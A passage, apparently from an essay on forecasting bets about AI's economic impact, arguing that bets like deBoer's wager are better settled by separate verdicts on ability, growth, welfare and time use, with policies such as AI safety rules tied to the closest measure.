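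A separate verdict on each measure keeps more information than a single yes or no. The invented economy would meet the threshold for ability but not those for growth, welfare and time use. Manifold users have done something similar with deBoer's wager by creating a market for each condition, and at least one user prefers to bet on those markets.

Separate verdicts on each measure can't settle a single bet, but people can make several bets, and governments can tie each policy to the measure closest to its purpose. For example, a rise in unemployment could trigger income support, and results on AI capability tests could trigger safety rules. Before signing a bet, both sides could also apply the rule for settling it to a few hypothetical economies, and change the wording if either side thinks a result is absurd.
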